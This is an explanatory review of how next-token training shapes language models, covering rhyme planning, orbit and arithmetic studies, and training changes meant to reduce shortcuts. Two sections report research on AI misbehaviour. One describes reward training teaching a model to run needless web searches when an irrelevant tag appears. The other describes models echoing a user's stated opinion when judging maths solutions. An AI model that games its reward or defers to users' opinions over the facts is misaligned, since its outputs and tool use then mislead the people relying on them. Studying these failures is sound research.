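In ordinary language, the training signal from later tokens lowers the loss a great deal but matters less for learning grammar. Rofin and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 nats with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, which removes the signal from later tokens, yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both. The signal did help the models represent how far into the original story a passage came. The models were tiny, but the comparison changes only the training signal, so it isolates part of what the objective teaches better than a study of a finished chat model could.

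### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model can carry information that helps with later tokens without planning them. The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break.

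The model therefore planned for the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. Later work suggests that not every model does this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, with better results in larger models. But when they replaced the internal state at that point, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it for the rhyme.

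*What's the plan?* reports that steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state, can change the rhyme in many models. These findings are compatible if steering makes models use information that they would normally ignore. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this explanation. It counts something as a plan only if an internal representation causes both the later word and the words that prepare for it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. By this standard, models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead, although steering can bring out more planning in larger models.

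Rofin and colleagues found further evidence that apparent foresight in a model is not always planning. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, they looked for the features that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead. These features tended to be ones that mainly affected the next token rather than later ones. Neighbouring tokens often depend on the same things, such as the topic, so a state that helps predict one will also carry information about the others.

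Rhyming is also easier than the path-star task, because the previous line supplies the sound the new line must end with. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its rhymes don't show that pretraining alone teaches a model to choose them in advance.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a next-token model trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and divided each coordinate of a planet's position into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It predicted positions on new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about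 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Next, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this depends on the two masses and the distance r:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A program that searches for simple formulas was used to find the law that the model's predictions followed. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

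A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model couldn't have worked out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model again produced a wrong law.

But a model could have learned Newton's law and still fail the test, which measures whether it applies the law to a new task. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from an orbit and the force values for 10 of them, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, though all three could have stated Newton's law if asked.

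Learning Newton's law of gravitation instead of Kepler's laws would also not have improved the model's predictions on the training data. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse, and a model could predict it perfectly by continuing the ellipse. Newton's law compresses data better than Kepler's laws only when the data also include things like tides, falling objects or planets that disturb each other's orbits.

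Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the design of the model can decide which description it learns. They found that the original model's tokens were part of the problem. Each bin starts out as an unrelated symbol, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it had learned this only roughly. They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could see and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

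| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse, but it can calculate an acceleration, as one would using Newton's laws. The models with a long context predicted orbits more accurately, so lower loss went with the less Newtonian description. The compression argument might lead us to expect the opposite. These models minimised squared error and didn't predict tokens, so the result doesn't show that next-token models would also calculate accelerations if given a shorter context.

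### Arithmetic from many partial rules

The orbit example doesn't show whether a model learns a general procedure when the corpus does contain many different cases of it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers short enough to be single tokens, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between prompts to find which parts produced the answer.

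In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the model were enough to explain most of its performance on each arithmetic operation. An automatic method matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or had a certain remainder after division. Many neurons each add a little to the correct number's score, which ends up the highest, although no single neuron calculates the answer.

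To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. On sums where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. The model still got many of these sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined effect boosted the correct answer less. In Pythia, the same kind of mechanism already produced most correct answers at the earliest training snapshot that could do arithmetic well, and the model kept building on it. The researchers suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, much as they learn short word sequences first.

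It is less clear that such a "bag of heuristics" is different from an algorithm. Consider three rules for 226 − 68:

- The answer is between 150 and 180.
- Its last digit is 8.
- It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 satisfies all three. If the model applied rules like these without error to every sum in a certain range, it would have a correct algorithm for that range, even though each rule only narrows down the answer.

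Written subtraction uses the same few steps for every digit, so it works on numbers of any length. A model that relies on rules for ranges such as 150 to 180 needs new rules for larger numbers. In terms of compression, its collection of rules keeps growing with the range of numbers, while the written method stays the same size. The collection becomes a shortcut when it fails on sums the user expects the model to handle, and Llama 3 8B failed on some sums even within the range tested.

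The architecture and the tokens also favour partial rules. A model that receives 226 as one token can't easily work digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might behave differently. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step before producing a token. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating an Othello board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, but their model had eight. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that found the Othello model also uses many separate rules.

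Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. A model whose rules reliably subtract single digits can subtract long numbers by applying those rules repeatedly, writing down each result before starting the next step. Malach's theorem describes this situation, in which a predictor far too simple to compute the answer directly can still carry out an algorithm. A network can therefore use a collection of heuristics internally and still follow a general method in the text it writes.

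### Recent results in mathematics

Current systems rely heavily on written reasoning and can do far more than the models in these experiments. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician,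 confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A second case involved less human guidance. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time, and many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation found by AI. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

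These results rule out the claim that systems built on text prediction can only recombine familiar text. No corpus contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results assumed that no such algorithm for 3-SAT existed, so existing text would likely have continued by denying that one exists. Someone could still call a new proof a recombination of known steps, but mathematicians' proofs are too, so the word would no longer describe a limit on what these systems can do.

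The results don't show how much of this ability comes from predicting text. Developers had also given these systems post-training, and the systems could reason at length before answering. To measure the contribution of the pretraining objective, researchers would need to compare models that differed only in that objective, giving them the same post-training and letting them reason for equally long.

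## Which changes to training reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Some remedies in earlier experiments, such as collocation masking and teacherless training, hide an easy clue. Others add a prediction that ordinary training leaves out, as masked diffusion and the identity bridge do for reversed facts. Researchers designed most of these remedies for one known weakness each. Which broader changes could help depends on why prediction differs from the intended task. If the model learns an easier rule than the one that predicts best, a different objective may favour the better rule. If the best predictions aren't the answers the user wants, developers can reward correct answers instead of likely text. If a misleading cue predicts almost every training example, developers can change how the model learns from those examples or correct for the cue when the model is in use.

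### Predicting several tokens at once

Under teacher forcing, the correct previous token often gives the next one away. Multi-token prediction makes this harder to exploit. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from every position:

$$L_n = -\sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

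A model trained to predict four tokens at once (n = 4) has to predict "bird", "catches", "the" and "worm" from "The early" alone. The four predictions share most of the network, but each has its own final layer. After training, developers can drop the extra layers and generate text one token at a time as usual.

Multi-token prediction gives more weight to decisions that affect later text. On a path-star graph with five arms, guessing the arm adds log 5 to a next-token model's loss only once. If the model must predict all four nodes of the arm at the start, the same guess adds log 5 four times. When a model predicts n tokens at once, Gloeckle and colleagues count n(n+1)/2 loss terms that depend on a hard decision, compared with n for a token that decides nothing (10 and 4 when n = 4). They offer this difference as a speculative explanation of why multi-token prediction helps.

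Among models of six sizes trained on code, the smallest wrote worse programs with multi-token prediction than without it. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained with multi-token prediction solved 12% more problems than the one trained without it on one set of programming tasks, and 17% more on another. Predicting more tokens didn't always help. On the second set, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 30.0% of the problems at the first attempt when trained to predict one token, 33.8% with four tokens and 30.7% with eight.

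The gains were less consistent on ordinary language. On six standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered the average. Summaries improved, though by less when the models had more training data. On grade-school maths problems, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

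These benchmarks don't show whether the models relied less on shortcuts, but two artificial tests come closer. In the first, small models were tested on children's stories whose characters had random two-token names, so a model could complete a name only by copying it from earlier in the story. Models with up to 30 million parameters learned to do this far better with two-token prediction, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters, and for all but the two smallest models when the training data was mostly books. In the second test, on polynomial algebra, multi-token prediction improved accuracy even on expressions longer than those in training, although accuracy on these remained low.

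Developers have since used the method in larger models. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gains in reasoning as stronger at that scale. But developers also have reason to use the method for speed. Its extra layers can draft several tokens for the model to check together, which made generation about three times as fast in Gloeckle and colleagues' tests. The method's use in large models is therefore weak evidence that it reduces shortcuts.

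### Predicting the model's next internal state

A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to keep a summary of the text that would be enough to predict the rest. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training task that requires such a summary. Let h<sub>t</sub> be the model's final internal state at position t, from which it predicts the next token. A small extra network has to predict the following state from this one and the next token alone:

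$$(h_t,\; x_{t+1}) \;\longmapsto\; \hat{h}_{t+1} \approx h_{t+1}$$

The loss penalises the difference between the predicted and actual states, as well as the usual errors in predicting tokens. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model makes both kinds of prediction perfectly, h<sub>t</sub> contains everything in the preceding text that helps to predict the rest. This is because one could generate the whole continuation from h<sub>t</sub>, without looking back at the text, by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the state. Developers can drop the extra network after training.

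On path-star graphs, the method solved close to 100% of new cases in all three shapes tested: two arms of nine nodes, five arms of four, and seven arms of six. This is strong evidence because Teoh and colleagues kept the original conditions, including a fixed set of 200,000 training graphs and 100 possible labels. Multi-token prediction didn't succeed on all three shapes under the same conditions.

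The correct path stayed visible during training, so the Clever Hans cheat was still available. But the small network could not access the list of links, so the state at the start node had to contain enough information to predict the later states. Computing the path in advance was one way to provide that information.

Next-latent prediction also helped with a number puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models often wrote two valid equations and then a false third one with the target as its answer. Next-token training solved 33.1% of the puzzles. Next-latent prediction solved 58.7% and multi-token prediction 57.3% when both predicted eight steps ahead. The gap was wider when they predicted one step ahead, with 54.8% and 39.2% solved.

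The large improvements in planning came only from artificial tasks, and the gain on ordinary text was small. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 59.2% with next-latent prediction and 58.8% without it, and the model trained with it was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

Looking one step ahead barely increased training time, but looking eight steps ahead cut the number of training steps per second by 44%. Multi-token prediction slowed training by a similar amount in this comparison. Gloeckle and colleagues avoided that slowdown by removing layers from the shared part of the network.

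### Mixing the correct answer with the model's guess

Soft teacher forcing leaves the prediction target alone and changes the input. Fahes and colleagues first run the model on the correct text to get its probabilities for each token. They then replace the embedding of each correct token in the response, e<sub>correct</sub>, with a mixture:

$$e = \alpha \sum_{v} p(v)\, e_v + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{correct}}$$

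The sum averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. The value of α is random and usually close to 0 or 1, so the model sometimes trains on almost exactly the correct text and sometimes on something close to its own predictions.

On grade-school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of seven models by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points. For Gemma2-2B, the best version reached 49.3%, 2.9 points more than scheduled sampling. Adding random noise to the embeddings instead raised accuracy by less than 1 point over ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit depends on using the model's own predictions.

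Fahes and colleagues measured these gains on real maths problems but didn't test whether reduced reliance on shortcuts caused them. On a path-star graph, the method would blur the first node, which the model predicts with low confidence, and leave the later ones almost intact. The model would then sometimes have to predict the second node from input that doesn't identify the first. This resembles Frydenlund's successful experiments with hiding parts of the path, but nobody has reported trying the method on these graphs. The method makes training take 42% longer, and Fahes and colleagues tested it only by fine-tuning models of up to 9 billion parameters on maths.

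### Rewarding correct answers

All these methods still train a model to match its training text. If that text contains both good and bad ways of answering, a well-calibrated model will reproduce both. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

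Some training examples gave only the parity of a string of bits, while others gave a long solution that updated the parity after each bit. The long solutions are easy to learn because each step combines the previous result with one more bit. Learning to give the answer in a single step is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits. The network is large enough to represent the one-step solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

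If a fraction p of the examples are long, the model learns to write a long, correct solution with probability p. Otherwise it guesses a short answer, which is right half the time. Sampling from its probabilities therefore gives an accuracy of (1 + p)/2.

But if the program always picks the most probable token, the model may never use the method it has learned. A long solution begins with the first bit, and half of the short guesses happen to match that bit. Once the model has written it, the probabilities of continuing and of stopping are

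$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if more than a third of the training solutions are long. When 25% are long, the probability of stopping is 0.6, so a model that picks the most likely token always gives a short answer and does no better than chance. Transformers trained on 50-bit inputs with this mixture still scored about 50% after roughly 10 million examples.

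Reinforcement learning changes the mixture. In the simplest version, the model generates answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. All the long answers survive but only half the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double each round. These are the expected values when 10% of the original solutions are long:

| Rounds of reward | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with the most probable token |
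|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 100% |

A starting share of 1% would take six rounds to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this result for a simplified linear model. In their experiments, transformers improved just as suddenly with three reinforcement learning algorithms.

Reward only helped when the model had already learned something from the long solutions. In one experiment, small models trained on five-digit multiplication problems, a quarter of which showed the working. Their accuracy stayed close to 0% during next-token training and rose rapidly once they were trained with reward. With seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the examples, the models never learned the long method, and reward didn't help.

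The results carried over to a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on grade-school maths problems, with the reasoning removed from 95% of the examples. Further training with rewards quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on the full reasoning, and then higher. By then its answers no longer looked like the fine-tuning examples, so it was probably also using what it had learned in pretraining.

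This may partly explain why reinforcement learning made the answers of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 longer. A common explanation is that some problems need more computation than a network can do before writing its first token. Parity doesn't need that much, but the answers still grew longer because long answers were correct more often. Both explanations may apply to real reasoning models. However, the theory assumes that the corpus contains some correct worked solutions, and it doesn't explain how models find methods that nobody has written down.

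Training with rewards also requires a reliable way to check answers. It doesn't remove every bias from pretraining, since o1-preview, which was trained this way, still decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones.

### Shortcuts learned from reward

Rewarding a model for its final answer can teach it new shortcuts, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached that answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model that could search the web and run Python, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one version, every factual question began with the tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", which was irrelevant to whether a search was needed.

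They then added the tag to grade-school maths problems. The model's rate of web searches was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Before training, the tag had made almost no difference. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers would hardly have discouraged the searches. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on the same problems.

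Tags that suggested programming didn't have a similar effect when the researchers attached them to maths problems in training. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had got better at factual questions during training but not at maths, so it hadn't learned a useful habit of running programs for the tag to trigger. When they attached the programming tags to factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore seems to trigger a tool only if the model has learned to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suits it. The model presumably learned what a phrase like "web index" suggests during pretraining, and that association may have made the new shortcut easier to learn.

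The strength of the link between the cue and the type of question also mattered. For the formatting cue, the shortcut was clear when at least 80% of the examples with that cue were factual questions, but it nearly vanished at 70%.

To remove a shortcut in tool use, one study used a second language model to judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches on the maths problems fell to almost zero, and accuracy didn't fall. Running the judge adds computation to training, and its mistakes distort the reward. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single training run for each condition.

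### Learning examples at the same speed

When a shortcut fits most of the training data, the few exceptions could still teach the model the right rule. Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Learning Is Not A Race* that the model often doesn't learn the rule from these exceptions because it learns the easy examples too quickly.

In the main experiment, each string starts with random letters, followed by padding, and the model has to repeat the letters at the end. In 80% of the strings, the padding is the same letters shifted forward one place in the alphabet, so "gravity" would become "hsbwjuz". The model can either copy the letters from the start or decode the padding. In the other 20%, the padding is random, so only copying works.

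The easy strings reached almost zero loss within the first 50 training steps. After that, only the hard strings produced a training signal, and the models could memorise them instead of learning to copy. The models got every training string right, but did worse on new hard strings as the researchers packed more strings into each context. Each batch still contained the same strings, so the models weren't getting less information.

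To slow down the easy examples, they start with a low learning rate and add a penalty to the loss. Let f<sub>k</sub> be the model's score for the correct token, f<sub>c</sub> its score for another token and V the size of the vocabulary. One version of the penalty is

$$\lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{c \neq k}(f_k - f_c)^2\right)$$

Cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding larger gaps between the correct token and the others, and the penalty limits those gaps. In a harder version of the copying task, with five letters and 2,000 characters of padding, a related penalty raised accuracy on new strings to 100%. After ordinary training, the model got only about 30% of the characters right.

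On path-star graphs, the method helped but didn't solve the problem. With two arms, average accuracy rose from 28.9% to 65.5%, compared with 50% for following a random arm. With five arms, it rose from 0.1% to 11.7%, still below the 20% expected from following a random arm.

Yang, Puli and Ranganath also fine-tuned GPT-2 to copy a word inserted into sentences from the Bible or Shakespeare. The penalty raised accuracy from 86.3% to 98.1% on the Bible and from 70.3% to 76.6% on Shakespeare. The shortcut in this test is still artificial, even though the sentences are natural.

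The penalty adds little computation, but developers have to choose its strength, λ, and the loss is harder to optimise. In ordinary text, some tokens are easier to predict than others, so learning them faster isn't always a sign of a shortcut. The penalty also discourages very confident predictions, so the best predictor under this loss no longer matches the corpus's frequencies exactly.

### Averaging over edited inputs

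Someone who uses a model often can't retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct for a known shortcut while the model is in use. One of their tasks is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is right. The user's message also includes an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", which may sway the model. The method makes one copy of the message for each possible opinion, runs the model on every copy and takes a weighted average:

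$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

Here x<sub>s</sub> is the message edited to contain opinion s, M is the model's probability that the solution is correct, and the weights w<sub>s</sub> add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on the opinion the user actually gave, as long as the weights don't.

Matton and colleagues prove that the best weight for each opinion is the probability that it accompanied this kind of solution in the training data. The result follows from the rule for averaging over an unknown quantity, and it assumes that the model's probabilities match the training data and that the edits change only the opinion.

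In general, the trained model and unlabelled test data aren't enough to determine these weights. Suppose a model gives a solution a 90% chance of being correct when the user approves of it and 30% when the user doesn't. If users approved of such solutions in 60% of the training cases, the best estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. If they approved in 80% of cases, it is 78%. Training sets with either approval rate can produce the same two predictions, so we can't tell from the predictions which estimate is right.

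One way round this is to use fixed weights, such as equal ones. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights rank the solutions in the same order as the best weights would, although the probabilities may be wrong. Another way is to estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited message as text. This works only if the model's text probabilities match the data behind its judgements, and if no edit makes the message more or less natural for some other reason.

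To test the method, they fine-tuned six open models on data with a strong link between the shortcut and the label, then reversed the link in the test. A second task was to tell lawyers from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The table gives the chance that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, no fine-tuning | Occupation, no fine-tuning |
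|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | – | – |

The third column shows that the models already followed the user's opinion on maths before this fine-tuning. Averaging removed much of the effect, but a score of about 0.6 is still poor. The fine-tuned models in the table trained on both the messages and the labels. When they trained on the labels alone, their text probabilities were a worse guide, and equal weights did better on both tasks. In that case, balanced data did clearly better on maths, scoring 0.791 compared with 0.676.

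The method needs one run of the model for each value of the shortcut, plus a reliable way to edit the text. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in the biographies. Users also have to know what the shortcut is, so any cue they haven't noticed keeps its effect. They must also be able to change the cue without changing the correct answer, so the method can't fix errors like GPT-4's "changed" for "chanted", where the coded message contains no separate cue to edit.
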